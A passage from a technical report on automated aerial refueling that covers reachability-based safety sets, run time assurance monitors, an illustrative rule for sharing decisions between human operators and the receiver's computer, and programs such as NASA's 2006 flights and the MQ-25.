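Here u₁ is the receiver's speed, u₂ is its turn rate, and v₀ is the tanker's speed. If both aircraft fly straight on the same heading, the first equation reduces to v₀ − u₁, so the gap shrinks whenever the receiver flies faster than the tanker. The u₂ terms appear because the distances are measured from the receiver, so the tanker's relative position shifts when the receiver turns.

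Each maneuver uses a simple control law. The receiver's speed is the tanker's speed plus an amount proportional to the remaining distance, within fixed limits. A similar formula controls its turns.

### Capture sets and unsafe sets

For each maneuver, the computer needs a capture set and an unsafe set. The capture set contains every state from which the maneuver will bring the receiver to its destination within a given time. The unsafe set contains every state from which the maneuver will take the receiver into a danger zone around the tanker. The danger zone is a disk with a notch at the boom so that the receiver can refuel.

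Both are reachable sets, meaning sets of states that lead to a given target within a given time. The receiver should reach the target in one case and must avoid it in the other.

The capture set and the unsafe set can overlap. From some states, the Contact maneuver brings the receiver to the boom on time but through the danger zone. An order to make contact is therefore acceptable only if the receiver is inside the capture set and outside the unsafe set. If it is outside both, the order is safe but the receiver won't arrive in time.

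### The equation behind the sets

To calculate such a set, the method gives every state a number, φ, which is zero or less inside the target and positive outside it. It then works backward in time to find the states that lead there. If τ is the time allowed, φ obeys a Hamilton-Jacobi equation:

∂φ/∂τ + H(x, ∇φ) = 0, starting from φ(x, 0) = φ₀(x)

H(x, p) = −max over d, min over u, of pᵀf(x, u, d)

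| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x | The state, made up of x₁, x₂ and x₃ |
| φ(x, τ) | Zero or less if the receiver gets from state x to the target in time τ |
| φ₀(x) | The same number with no time allowed, so that only states already in the target count |
| ∇φ, or p | How steeply φ changes as each part of the state changes |
| f(x, u, d) | How the state changes each second, from the three equations above |
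| u | The receiver's speed and rate of turn |
| d | Disturbances, such as a change in the tanker's speed |
| H | The Hamiltonian, which determines how φ changes as the time allowed increases |

The product pᵀf is the rate at which φ changes as the receiver flies. A receiver trying to reach its target wants φ to fall, so the calculation picks the u that makes this product smallest. It also picks the d that makes it largest, as if the disturbance were an opponent trying to keep the receiver away. (The paper writes the equation with a clock that runs up to zero. The minus sign in H fits time counted backward from the deadline, as here.)

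Most of the paper's calculations are simpler because the control law fixes u and the tanker's speed is constant. Each state then has only one possible future, so solving the equation only requires calculating where the receiver will be after τ seconds.

An unsafe set must also include states that lead into the danger zone before the time is up. Otherwise, a receiver that would hit the tanker after 3 seconds and be well past it after 10 would count as safe.

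### What the simulations showed

Ding and colleagues calculated a 10-second capture set for the Precontact maneuver. The target was a small box behind the tanker, with the receiver's heading within 20 degrees of the tanker's. From any state in the capture set, the receiver is guaranteed to reach this target within 10 seconds, as long as the real aircraft behaves like the model.

They used capture sets to time the whole refueling, working backward from the last maneuver, Rejoin. They looked for the shortest time that made Rejoin's capture set large enough to contain the whole target of the maneuver before it, then did the same for each earlier maneuver. In the simulation, a receiver that finished one maneuver was always in a position to complete the next. An operator could use the capture sets to check whether the receiver could carry out an order before giving it.

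A second simulation started with the receiver dangerously close to the tanker. Backing straight up to the boom would have been quickest, but it would have taken the receiver through the danger zone. Without any operator command, the receiver sped up toward the front, turned left after 6 seconds and moved back after 16. At 24 seconds it had completed the fallback and could safely try to make contact.

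Ding and colleagues found the escape sequence by running repeated simulations with several reachable sets, so the aircraft was not yet working it out for itself. In flight, a remote operator with the 3.75-second response time of the earlier example might have had time to approve the later maneuvers, but probably not the first.

In the next test, the tanker's speed could vary within a range. The Contact maneuver's capture set shrank and its unsafe set grew, because the calculation assumes the worst speed at every moment. A receiver that could have gone straight back to the boom might now have to return to the precontact waypoint first. The worst-case assumption has some basis in practice, since in the KC-46A accident of October 2022 the tanker's pilot cut engine power without telling the boom operator or the fighter.

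Planning for the worst can also make an aircraft too cautious to be useful. Designers of self-driving cars face the same problem. *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Probabilistic Planning Frameworks* (Leung, Schmerling and colleagues, 2018) describes the challenge as allowing for uncertainty about human drivers without unduly affecting the car's own planning, and proposes a safety controller that intervenes as little as possible.

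At high accuracy, computing the sets took between 70 and about 1,400 times as long as the flight being simulated, so a 10-second set would take between 12 minutes and almost 4 hours. Ding and colleagues therefore calculated the sets in advance and had the simulated receiver look them up. This is practical for a procedure that air forces fly the same way each time, but it works only for maneuvers that somebody has anticipated.

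### What the refueling model leaves out

The model is two-dimensional and leaves out altitude. Ding and colleagues justify this by arguing that a large change of altitude could take the receiver out of sight, and the human operators would then suspend the mission. But a breakaway depends on both aircraft changing altitude. The escape that takes the receiver in front of the tanker also seems likely to take it out of sight, because the boom operator is looking backward.

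Adding altitude would take much more computation, because the method divides each variable into steps and calculates φ for every combination. With 100 steps per variable, three variables give a million combinations, and adding altitude and vertical speed raises that to 10 billion. *Fast Reachable Set Approximations via State Decoupling Disturbances* (2016) puts the practical limit at fewer than about five variables.

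All the results also come from simulations that use very simple control laws and assume the receiver's position is known exactly. A false position reading would make the receiver's computer look up the wrong state.

The paper's most important omission for decision authority is an algorithm that determines what the receiver does. The sets can show that an order is dangerous, but the paper leaves it to future work to combine them with operator commands and the aircraft's state.

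The group's later journal article, *Reachability calculations for vehicle safety during manned/unmanned vehicle interaction* (Ding, Sprinkle and colleagues, 2012), partly does this. It gives systematic procedures for choosing when the aircraft may switch maneuvers. The switching conditions ensure that the aircraft stays out of danger, reaches its target and can remain where it should. The article also deals with disturbances and delayed commands.

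That article used refueling as an example but did not test it in flight. Ding's doctoral dissertation, *Methods for Reachability-based Hybrid Controller Design*, reports experiments on real hardware. A small four-rotor drone followed a moving ground target using switching rules based on reachable sets, and coped well with significant disturbances. This is decent evidence that the method can work outside a simulation, though a mistake by a small drone does much less harm than one by an aircraft refueling behind a tanker.

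### Using an unsafe set to trigger a switch

Run time assurance is a mechanism used to keep an aircraft within a set of safe states. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) describe its basic parts in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*. A primary controller, which may be a person or complicated software, sends a command. Before the aircraft carries it out, a monitor predicts the state that would follow. If that state is safe, the command goes through unchanged; otherwise, a switch replaces it with one from a simpler backup controller.

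A state can be allowed now and still be unsafe. In one example, a wingman must stay at least 30 meters from the lead aircraft. A wingman slightly more than 30 meters away is obeying the rule, but may be flying too fast to avoid breaking it.

For a straight approach, Hobbs and colleagues derive the highest safe speed from the distance left and the braking available. If the receiver can slow by 1 meter per second squared, that speed is the square root of twice the distance. A receiver 6 meters from its limit can close at up to about 3.5 meters per second if it brakes at once. Allowing for the remote operator's response time lowers the maximum to about 1.35 meters per second. A distance and speed that are safe when the computer is responsible for braking can therefore be unsafe when the operator is.

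The escape maneuver's unsafe set, from the refueling study, could mark the switching boundary. If the receiver is in the unsafe set of its current maneuver, continuing will take it into the danger zone, so it will have to switch at some point. If it is also in the escape maneuver's unsafe set, switching to that escape will no longer keep it out of the danger zone. The monitor must therefore switch before the receiver enters that second set, with a buffer for delays and measurement errors. Until then, the rule can still give a person time to decide.

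Hobbs and colleagues describe a popular approach to choosing among several available escapes, which is to wait until only one still works and then use it. This interferes least with the primary controller. Refueling would need a larger buffer, because the tanker's crew also have to understand what the receiver is doing.

In automatic ground collision avoidance, the pilot is the primary controller and the pull-up is the backup. The system simulates its recovery during the flight instead of looking up a stored set, which suits the constantly changing ground beneath an aircraft. Stored sets suit refueling better because the tanker and its danger zone are always much the same.

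A switch that returns control as soon as the aircraft is safe can go back and forth at the boundary, as can automation that responds to a single workload threshold. One remedy is to latch the backup so that it stays in control until a further condition is met, such as the aircraft reaching a particular position or a human operator assessing the problem and taking control back.

The ground collision system also must not start a recovery while the fighter is taking fuel. Hobbs and colleagues call this kind of restriction an interlock, and give the example of a robot physically connected to another, where a sudden movement could damage both. A receiver on the boom is similarly connected to the tanker, so an escape that is safe at precontact could tear the boom off after contact. The receiver and the boom operator therefore need a way to disconnect before an escape begins.

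Two monitors can also issue conflicting commands, such as a climb to avoid the ground and a turn to stay out of forbidden airspace. Hobbs and colleagues describe an experimental design that responds to the most critical threat first, as a pilot would, and an alternative that looks for one maneuver to avoid both. The alternative can find better maneuvers, but it costs more and takes longer to build.

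Run time assurance is attractive for certification mainly because engineers can concentrate on proving the monitor, switch and backup, and don't have to repeat that proof when the primary controller changes. The guarantee still depends on the model and the sensors. A run time assurance system gives the backup final authority at the boundary, but it doesn't specify which person or computer decides before then, or who may send the receiver forward again afterward.

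### An illustrative rule for the approach

The following rule is an example written for this report, and no air force uses it. It applies when a receiver has left the precontact position and is approaching the boom, and the computer detects a possible drift toward the tanker. Someone must then decide whether the receiver continues or withdraws to precontact.

The rule first sets a deadline, which is the last moment at which the computer can start a withdrawal with half a second to spare. If the computer needs half a second to act and slow the aircraft, the deadline comes 1 second before the time available runs out.

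A party is fit to decide if it meets three conditions:

- **Time.** Its command can reach the aircraft by the deadline. In the earlier example, this takes 3.5 seconds for the remote operator. The boom operator, using a direct command, might need 2.5 seconds. If a person is busy, the software uses a longer time based on measurements of people under a similar workload.
- **Awareness.** A person has a current view of the gap. The computer has two independent position measurements that agree.
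- **Health.** The party's command path works. A person must also have accepted the role at precontact.

The crews also decide at precontact whether a needless withdrawal would have minor or serious consequences, which depends mainly on the receiver's fuel. The expected-loss comparison favored the computer when the consequences would be minor and a person when they would be serious.

The software reads the table from the top and applies the first row that fits.

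| Row | Situation | Who decides | What happens at the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A withdrawal or breakaway has begun | The computer, which may only complete it | The maneuver continues |
| 2 | Nobody is fit to decide | The computer, which may only withdraw | The receiver is already withdrawing |
| 3 | A needless withdrawal would cost little, and the computer is fit | The computer | It withdraws unless the drift has stopped |
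| 4 | The remote operator is fit | The remote operator | The computer withdraws if no answer has come |
| 5 | The boom operator is fit | The boom operator | The computer withdraws if no answer has come |
| 6 | Only the computer is fit | The computer | It withdraws unless the drift has stopped |

Whoever has the decision keeps it until the deadline unless they become unfit to make it. The software then reads the table again, and a new holder's response time starts from zero. A party that has lost the decision can't get it back until the receiver is steady at precontact and everyone has accepted their roles again. The ground station and the tanker both show who has the decision. Anyone may call a breakaway at any time.

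The table below applies the rule to a case where the receiver is 6 meters from its limit and short of fuel, and everyone's information and equipment are in order.

| Closing speed | Time available | Deadline | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s | 5.5 s | 4.5 s | The remote operator |
| 1.2 m/s | 4.4 s | 3.4 s | The boom operator |
| 1.5 m/s | 3.25 s | 2.25 s | The computer |

With plenty of fuel, the computer decides at all three speeds. It decides even at 1.0 meter per second, when a person has time to answer, because a mistaken withdrawal would only require another attempt, which the remote operator can order from precontact.

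### When the operator orders the receiver to continue

Suppose the receiver is short of fuel and closing at 1.0 meter per second. The remote operator has the authority to decide and answers in time. The operator remembers that the position readings jumped earlier in the flight, and repeats the order to continue. The monitor still predicts that the receiver will cross its limit.

The operator's order should not always prevail, because one mistaken memory could then destroy two aircraft. But if the monitor always prevailed, there would be no point in asking the operator. The rule therefore has to address separately which measurement to believe and how close the receiver may come.

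The operator may reject a measurement but may not change the limit. If the operator rejects one position sensor, the software repeats its prediction using the other. The receiver continues if the second sensor shows it holding steady. It withdraws if the second sensor also shows a drift, or if the operator has rejected both.

This uses the operator's knowledge of the sensor's history without letting the receiver fly with no reliable sensor. However, the operator loses the final say at the limit, and glare that affects both sensors could make a receiver withdraw when it badly needs fuel. The people aboard the tanker would share the risk of continuing, and they have not agreed to rely on the remote operator's memory. That is a reason to limit the operator's authority, even though the operator could object that a person should be free to take the risk.

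### Checking the table

The rule must ensure that exactly one party holds the decision at every moment, that no party receives it without time to respond, that it does not switch rapidly between parties, and that there is always a fallback.

A designer can check the first requirement by hand. The rows depend on five yes-or-no questions: whether a withdrawal has begun, whether each of the three parties is fit, and whether a needless withdrawal would have only minor consequences. The answers can combine in 32 ways. Row 1 covers 16 of them, and rows 2 to 6 cover 2, 4, 6, 3 and 1. Every combination has a row, and only one applies because the rows are read from the top.

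Rapid switching is also fairly easy to rule out, because each party can hold the decision only once per approach. At most, the decision passes from the remote operator to the boom operator and then to the computer before a forced withdrawal.

Time is harder to check, because the situation can change after the operator receives the decision. If the receiver is closing at 1.0 meter per second, the deadline is 4.5 seconds. Suppose that after 2 seconds, with 4 meters left, the receiver begins to close at 1.5 meters per second. If the software kept the original deadline, the receiver would be 0.25 meters from its limit when the withdrawal started, but it needs 1.125 meters to stop.

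The software must therefore keep recalculating the deadline. At the new speed, the deadline falls about 2.9 seconds after the drift began. The operator's command can't arrive until 3.5 seconds, so the operator can no longer decide in time and the computer takes over. Between calculations, the half-second margin has to cover any further change in speed. A designer could use reachable sets to check whether the margin is large enough in every state where a person may hold the decision.

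### A pilot and a software copilot

Real systems have too many combinations to check by hand, so engineers can use formal verification, in which a program searches a model for any sequence of events that breaks a stated requirement. If it finds one, it reports the sequence as a counterexample.

Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, tried this on a team made up of a human pilot and a software copilot. The researchers, mainly from Collins Aerospace and the Florida Institute of Technology, used a simulated tiltrotor aircraft flying in a city. In one scenario, tall buildings make the GPS position unreliable. The copilot compares it with two other sensors and reports the problem to the pilot, who agrees or disagrees that the GPS is bad. In the other scenario, a damaged vehicle blocks the landing pad, and the copilot suggests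 somewhere else to land. The pilot has final authority in both.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues checked the design in two stages. They first described what the pilot, the copilot and the sensors should each do, and proved that the whole team would have nine properties if each did so. One property was that the aircraft keeps using its current sensor if the pilot disagrees that the sensor is unreliable. The copilot must therefore accept a pilot's mistake about a sensor, whereas the refueling rule limits the effect of such a mistake. This difference seems reasonable because the pilot in the city has more time to notice and correct the mistake.

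They then translated the copilot's actual rules into a form a checking program could read. They ran 24 queries on the sensor scenario and 26 on the landing scenario.

The whole process, including the simulations, revealed nine errors. Five were in the copilot's design, two were in the translation, one was in the copilot's requirements, and one was in the description of the pilot. In one design error, the copilot didn't check that a replacement sensor was reliable before recommending it. A missing "equals" sign in a condition let the throttle go above its maximum. The copilot also didn't handle some of the pilot's answers.

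These mistakes are ordinary, which is a good argument for formal checking. A team could easily overlook a missing symbol in a review, and a test flight might never produce the conditions in which the error matters.

The checking program also proved properties that should have failed when one variable had the wrong type. The copilot that the team built didn't quite match the design from the first stage, because it didn't represent a "recommended" sensor separately. The proofs about the design therefore don't fully apply to the software.

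Delay also meant that the copilot sometimes repeated a command before the first one had taken effect. The team fixed this by storing the last command and blocking repeats until it had worked. A remote operator's station would need similar protection, since an operator who sees no response for a second may well send the command again.

The most important assumption in the model was that the pilot agrees or disagrees at the very next step whenever the copilot reports an unreliable sensor. Bhattacharyya and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can really impose requirements on a human, and they leave late and missing answers, such as those from a pilot with a high workload, to future work. Given the ground robot experiment, a prompt and relevant answer seems a lot to assume.

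A checker for the refueling rule shouldn't make that assumption. It could let the simulated operator answer correctly, wrongly, late or not at all, and search for any case in which the receiver crosses its limit. Late and missing answers should cause no failure, because the computer withdraws the receiver if no answer has arrived by the deadline.

A wrong answer from the remote operator could still let the receiver continue toward the tanker while everyone follows the rule. The checker would find a case in which one sensor correctly shows a drift, the other is stuck on a steady reading, and the remote operator rejects the correct one. A designer could remove this case by requiring the boom operator to look at the receiver and confirm any rejection. At a closing speed of 1.0 meter per second, the boom operator would not have time to do this after the remote operator answered. A receiver short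 of fuel would therefore have to withdraw more often, or the crews would have to settle the doubt about the sensor before the receiver left precontact.

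## Who holds authority in refueling as it is flown

Programs that have refueled aircraft automatically divide authority more simply than the illustrative rule does, by settling in advance who orders each step and who can stop it. The published accounts describe no case of a decision passing to the computer because a person had become too slow, although the computer makes some small decisions that a person would struggle to make in time.

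### The draft procedures for NATO

*Standardizing Automated Air-to-Air Refueling* (Pilling, 2019) describes step by step how the draft NATO concept would work. The draft covers one tanker and one receiver, either of which may be uncrewed, and follows the existing procedures for crewed aircraft as closely as possible.

| Step | What the receiver does | Tanker's crew or operator | Receiver's remote operator |
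|---|---|---|---|
| Rendezvous | Flies to the transition point, below and behind the tanker | Confirms that the aircraft share a data link | Orders the rendezvous |
| Transition point | Waits | Monitors positions and messages | Checks the navigation before approving a closer position |
| Waiting its turn | Flies in formation on the tanker's left | Clears it to that position | Approves the move |
| Approach and contact | Moves behind its refueling station, then makes contact | Clears it to each position | Approves each move |
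| Departure | Moves to the tanker's right, then leaves | Keeps control of the airspace | Orders both moves |

In the usual version of this rendezvous, an air traffic controller gives the receiver headings by voice until it joins a tanker flying a holding pattern. In the draft, the receiver's computer takes over this job and works out the route from the tanker's position data. Automating this decision seems safe because the route ends 1,000 feet below the tanker and a person then checks the result.

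Commands travel mainly as digital versions of the phrases crews already use on the radio. The tanker clears the receiver to a named position, and the receiver's computer replies that it will comply, then reports again when the receiver arrives. If the receiver is already there, the computer replies that the action has already been completed. The operators can also talk to each other by voice.

Pilling's account does not make clear whether the receiver waits for the remote operator's approval before it moves. The operator approves every move, but the receiver's computer also responds to commands automatically and almost instantly, and the operator can override a tanker's command by sending the correct one. If the receiver waits for approval, this is management by consent. If it moves as soon as the tanker clears it, the operator has only an override, and the receiver may start moving before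 the operator has read the message. A final standard should specify which applies, at least for the move to contact.

The approvals may also be temporary. Pilling presents them as an assumption to keep until people understand uncrewed refueling better, and says one message, "Tank", might eventually be enough. The aircraft would then find the tanker, take fuel, leave and report back. The operator would still authorize the refueling, but would approve all the steps at once, before knowing how well the sensors would work that day.

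### The NASA and DARPA flights

The most detailed public record of an automated refueling comes from a 2006 demonstration sponsored by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and flown by NASA. *Autonomous Airborne Refueling Demonstration Phase I Flight-Test Results* (Dibley, Allen and Nabaa) describes an F/A-18 fighter that stood in for an uncrewed receiver, with a pilot in the front seat and a flight test engineer in the back. The tanker was a Boeing 707 trailing a hose and drogue.

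The team added equipment to the tanker only to measure its position and send that position to the receiver. Unlike the crew in the NATO draft, the tanker's crew therefore could not send the receiver digital commands, and presumably relied on the radio.

The pilot took off, flew to the tanker and held formation behind it. The system became ready only when the fighter was within 25 feet of a set position along each axis, the data link was working and several health checks had passed. The pilot then had to engage the automatic flight controls, and the engineer had to select the first automatic mode, before the software took control.

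| Mode | What the receiver does | What moves it forward | What moves it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trail | Holds position about 70 feet back | Engineer or timer | The pilot can disengage the system |
| Closure | Flies to 20 feet behind the drogue | Arrival at that position | Engineer orders a retreat |
| Precontact 1 | Holds at 20 feet | Engineer or timer, after the camera locks on to the drogue | Engineer orders a retreat |
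| Precontact 2 | Follows the drogue's movements from 20 feet | Engineer or timer | Engineer returns it to precontact 1 |
| Capture | Approaches at 1.5 feet per second | Software detects a successful contact | Software detects a miss, or engineer orders a withdrawal |
| Hold | Pushes the drogue forward to the refueling position | Engineer or timer starts the disconnect | The disconnect backs the receiver out |

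The same aircraft could therefore operate under management by exception with the timers on, and under management by consent for most moves with the timers off. Dibley and colleagues included the manual option so the team could test the system in stages.

While the system was engaged, the pilot's stick and pedals had no effect. To make even a small correction to the approach, the pilot had to take back control of the whole aircraft. Preset limits could also trigger this return to normal controls without the pilot. The pilot's takeover took one second, during which a receiver moving at 1.5 feet per second would travel 1.5 feet. In the 3.75 seconds that the remote operator in the earlier example needs, it would travel about 5.6 feet. An override from the ground would work at precontact but would come too late in the last few feet.

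### Six attempts and a false miss

On August 30, 2006, the system tried to connect six times and succeeded twice. (Pilling dates the first automated contact to 2007.) The three previous flights behind the 707 had ended early because of a hydraulic leak on the fighter, a failed drogue and interference on the data link.

The misses happened because air pushed ahead of the fighter's nose moved the drogue when it was about 8 feet from the probe, and the software followed it too slowly. In the first attempt, the drogue rose 1.8 feet above its average position. In the sixth, it settled in a new position early enough for the probe to catch up and connect.

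Covering eight feet at 1.5 feet per second takes just over 5 seconds. A remote operator with a 3.75-second response time would have to begin responding within about 1.6 seconds of the drogue's first movement, before it was clear whether the software would catch up. Dibley and colleagues instead gave the software a test to apply at the last moment. Once the probe reached a set distance from the drogue, it had to stay within a circle at least 4 inches inside the drogue's outer ring. If it left that circle before contact, the software declared a miss and backed the aircraft straight out, without following the drogue's movements.

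The project pilot had suggested the size of the circle, expecting about nine in ten attempts within it to succeed if the probe had little sideways or vertical motion. The pilot's experience therefore shaped the decision, even though no one made it during the approach.

On the second attempt, this test rejected an approach that would have worked. The software declared a miss, but the receiver kept moving forward as it slowed, and the drogue centered on the probe. The receiver backed out anyway. Dibley and colleagues preferred this error to a false report of contact, which would have driven the receiver forward into a loose drogue and forced the pilot to disengage. As in the comparison of expected losses, this preference was right as long as the receiver could quickly try again.

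The software also flew 5.5 to 8.5 feet lower than ideal after connecting. A human pilot keeps the hose in the shape it takes when it hangs freely, which means flying higher as the hose reels in. The team had assumed the drogue's average position before contact would be good enough. This supports the argument that people have useful knowledge that nobody has programmed, although an adjustable setting could correct this error on later flights.

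### The X-47B and Airbus's automatic boom

The US Navy's X-47B, an experimental aircraft without a cockpit, refueled in flight in April 2015. Space War's *X-47B unmanned aerial system demos in-flight refueling* (2015) reports that it moved into position behind a 707 tanker, connected with the drogue, disconnected and returned to base. Its software made the connection with nobody aboard, whereas the NASA flights had carried a pilot who could take over.

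People still supervised the aircraft after the pilot was removed. Costello and Xu, in *Using a run time assurance approach for certifying autonomy within naval aviation*, write that both demonstrations had a human "in or on the loop". "In the loop" usually means management by consent and "on the loop" management by exception, so the phrase doesn't establish whether the X-47B's operators approved each step or could only stop it. Costello and Xu add that people in such programs made sure the aircraft was tracking the drogue correctly and approaching safely. The Navy allowed both demonstrations under temporary clearances with many extra precautions.

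Airbus automated the boom on a crewed tanker, the A330 MRTT. The boom operator activates a system that uses cameras to find the receiver's receptacle and flies the boom toward it. Spanish authorities certified the system for daylight use in 2022. The receiver's pilot still flies the receiver, and the boom operator supervises the boom instead of flying it. This changes authority less than the American demonstrations did, because a person remains on each aircraft and the two can see each other.

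### The MQ-25, a tanker with nobody aboard

The Navy's MQ-25 is an uncrewed tanker that refuels piloted aircraft, the reverse of the arrangement in the X-47B flights. A Boeing-owned prototype first refueled an F/A-18 on June 4, 2021, according to Defense Daily's *Boeing Simulates Virtual MQ-25 Open Architecture Manned-Unmannned Teaming*. It later refueled an F-35C and an E-2D radar aircraft, according to Portal Obronny's *MQ-25 wraca do gry. Bezzałogowy tankowiec wydłuży zasięg lotniskowców* (2026).

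Human operators decide where the MQ-25A goes and what it does, and the aircraft controls how it flies there. The first of the Navy's own MQ-25As flew on April 25, 2026. According to Boeing (2026), remote operators, called air vehicle pilots, sent commands from a ground station and then monitored the aircraft as it followed a planned mission. On a second flight in July, the aircraft managed its own engine, guidance and flight controls after receiving commands, according to Boeing's *MQ-25A Stingray completes second test flight* (2026). Báo Mới's *UAV MQ-25 Mỹ không có phi công, hệ thống điều khiển*, citing Boeing, adds that operators can change the mission or call off the flight.

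In October 2026 the Navy announced that operators aboard the carrier USS Ronald Reagan had controlled an MQ-25 from more than 2,100 miles away, as Seapower's *MQ-25A Remotely Controlled By At-Sea Aircraft Carrier Control Station* (2026) reports. The carrier was in the Pacific, and the aircraft had taken off from Illinois. According to Satam's *MQ-25A Stingray Remotely Controlled from USS Ronald Reagan* (2026), the signals went through low-orbit satellites. A radio signal covers 2,100 miles in about a hundredth of a second, so any serious delay would come mostly from the equipment along the way. The test is good evidence that commands can reach the aircraft over that distance, but a test of authority in an emergency would also need to measure how quickly the aircraft responds.

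Delay probably matters less when the tanker is uncrewed than when the receiver is. The tanker mostly flies a steady course, and the pilot behind it can slow down and descend without asking anyone. But nobody aboard the tanker can start its half of a breakaway. If the pilot has to ask an operator on the carrier to do it, the command must cross both the radio and the satellite link.

Boeing is developing a more direct way for the receiving pilot to command the tanker. ASDNews' *Boeing Validates Software for Future Manned Unmanned Refueling Missions* (2024) describes a simulation in which an F/A-18 pilot ordered an MQ-25 to release its drogue. Boeing tested the command software in the air in October 2026 with two crewed propeller aircraft, over the military's Link 16 data network. It still has to integrate the software with the MQ-25 and the fighter. A direct breakaway command over the same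 network would be at least as useful as the drogue command.

The software also lets a second person command the tanker. In SourceHere's *Boeing tests new MQ-25 Stingray software for crewed-uncrewed teaming*, a Boeing manager describes commands from the cockpit as an option in addition to the usual ones from the carrier. This partly reverses the NATO draft, in which the tanker's operator commands the receiver. Defense Daily reports another simulation in which fighters, radar aircraft and patrol aircraft could all assign tasks to four virtual MQ-25s.

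A fighter pilot might order the drogue out while the operator on the carrier orders it in to save the fuel for another aircraft. If each command cancels the last, Mercier and colleagues call this pattern competition. The public accounts of these tests concentrate on whether commands get through and leave open whose command would prevail. A sensible ranking might let the carrier's operator decide who gets fuel but let either person stop a refueling that has become dangerous.

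Báo Mới's *UAV MQ-25 Mỹ đối mặt những thách thức nào* lists refueling itself among the remaining tests for the Navy's MQ-25. The Navy ordered its first three production aircraft in September 2026, with deliveries planned to start in 2029. Boeing and the Navy are preparing to send an MQ-25 to a carrier for the first time, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing, U.S. Navy Look To Future Of MQ-25 As Carrier Tests Loom*.

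### Certifying a receiver that decides for itself

The Navy's process for certifying aircraft as safe to fly assumes that a human operates or monitors them. Costello and Xu propose a way to certify a single task, taking fuel from a drogue, without that assumption. They chose a single task because certification officials are reluctant to approve a fully autonomous aircraft all at once.

In the usual certification process, officials establish what an aircraft will do in every relevant condition. Like Hoffman, who wrote about certifying Air Force systems, Costello and Xu consider this too expensive for autonomous software. They would instead establish what the aircraft will not do, using run time assurance to keep it inside a region where the software may decide how to fly.

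The "corridor of autonomy" is the only region in which the receiver's camera system is allowed to identify a drogue. In one worked example, the tanker is an F/A-18 with a refueling pod under its fuselage, and at a typical speed the drogue should trail about 42 feet behind the pod and 5 feet below it. The corridor is a cylinder around that point, with a radius of 5 feet and a length of 20 feet. If the software mistakes one of the tanker's round engine nozzles for a drogue, the monitor rejects the identification because the nozzle is outside the corridor.

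The other limit is a cone attached to the drogue, which Costello and Xu call the "cone of happiness". It narrows toward the coupler, the 8-inch opening at the drogue's center, because a pilot can accept more misalignment at 10 feet than at 5 inches. The receiver may continue as long as the tip of its probe stays inside the cone, and the monitor checks both the tip's current and projected positions. If the tip leaves the cone, the receiver slows and returns to precontact before trying again.

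The corridor is probably large enough for the drogue's ordinary movement. In the three NASA attempts that Dibley and colleagues describe in detail, the drogue moved no more than about 2 feet from its average position, though behind a different tanker. The cone is harder to judge because Costello and Xu leave its dimensions to flight tests. If it is too narrow, the receiver may keep retreating from approaches that would have worked, as it did on NASA's second attempt.

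The two limits give the monitor some protection against a bad sensor. It uses satellite navigation for the drogue's expected position and the camera for its apparent position. Costello and Xu assume that satellite navigation is accurate to within 4 inches, but the probe must hit the coupler with less than 4 inches of error. Navigation error alone could use up that margin, so the last part of the approach depends on the camera. If the camera locks on to the drogue's rim instead of its center, that point is still inside the corridor, and the software draws the cone around it. The monitor would then approve an approach that was likely to miss.

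Better recognition would reduce that risk. *Midair Refueling for Naval Jets, No Pilot Necessary* (Tucker, 2026) describes newer work by Costello and colleagues on training software to find a drogue. Costello estimates that the training may need 50,000 images, and a flight hour costs the government $45,000, so the team instead photographed a real drogue with 300 cameras and placed its image in video of refueling, adding different light, clouds and weather. The team's tests indicated that such images could train software for real refueling. This is promising evidence about recognition, but it can't show how often the software would misidentify a drogue during an actual approach.

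Costello and Xu report that flight clearance experts from the Department of Defense, NASA and industry examined their general approach and considered it a likely way to clear a limited region. This endorsement is useful because certification requires the agreement of experts like these, but it is not a clearance, and the paper contains no flight data. Costello and Xu also list problems that their limits don't yet cover, including emergencies, equipment failures, sensor limitations and cyberattacks.

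Under the proposal, humans would exercise their authority earlier. Officials would decide before any flight how far the aircraft may stray, and the monitor would apply that limit without human approval. This rule would easily handle the drifting receiver, which would return to precontact as soon as the monitor predicted that it would leave the allowed region. The rule does not specify how many times a receiver may retry, or who decides to stop trying when its fuel is low.

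### Which of the five factors they use

These arrangements address system health most clearly. The NASA receiver could not begin an automatic approach until its health checks had passed, and if the software later detected a fault, the system returned to standby. In the NATO draft, the messages between the aircraft include the condition of the data link. The remote operator also judges at the transition point whether both aircraft's systems are performing well enough.

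The designers treat situational awareness mainly as knowing where things are. NASA's software needed a camera lock before it could follow the drogue, and the Navy proposal limits where a drogue can be. Both are written conditions that a computer can check. The operator or crew still has to work out why a reading looks odd, so these rules would not automatically use the remote operator's memory of an earlier false reading.

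Response time influenced the designs, but they did not make it a condition for holding authority. NASA let software detect a miss, and Pilling calls for strict limits on message delays. In the NATO draft, the operator has the same right to override at every distance, even when a command from the ground would arrive too late.

NASA's preference for a false miss over a false contact is the clearest example of weighing the consequences of a mistake. The published rules give no similar instruction for a receiver that will be lost without fuel. A crew can weigh that risk, but software with fixed limits will retreat as readily when the tanks are nearly empty as when they are full.

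None of these rules seems to address operator workload explicitly. The NATO draft limits it indirectly by covering only one receiver at a time, but its operator may command several aircraft and has to follow both data messages and voice calls. NASA's single receiver had a pilot, an engineer and a control room watching it, so its flights provide little evidence about how well one remote operator would supervise the same approach while responsible for other aircraft.
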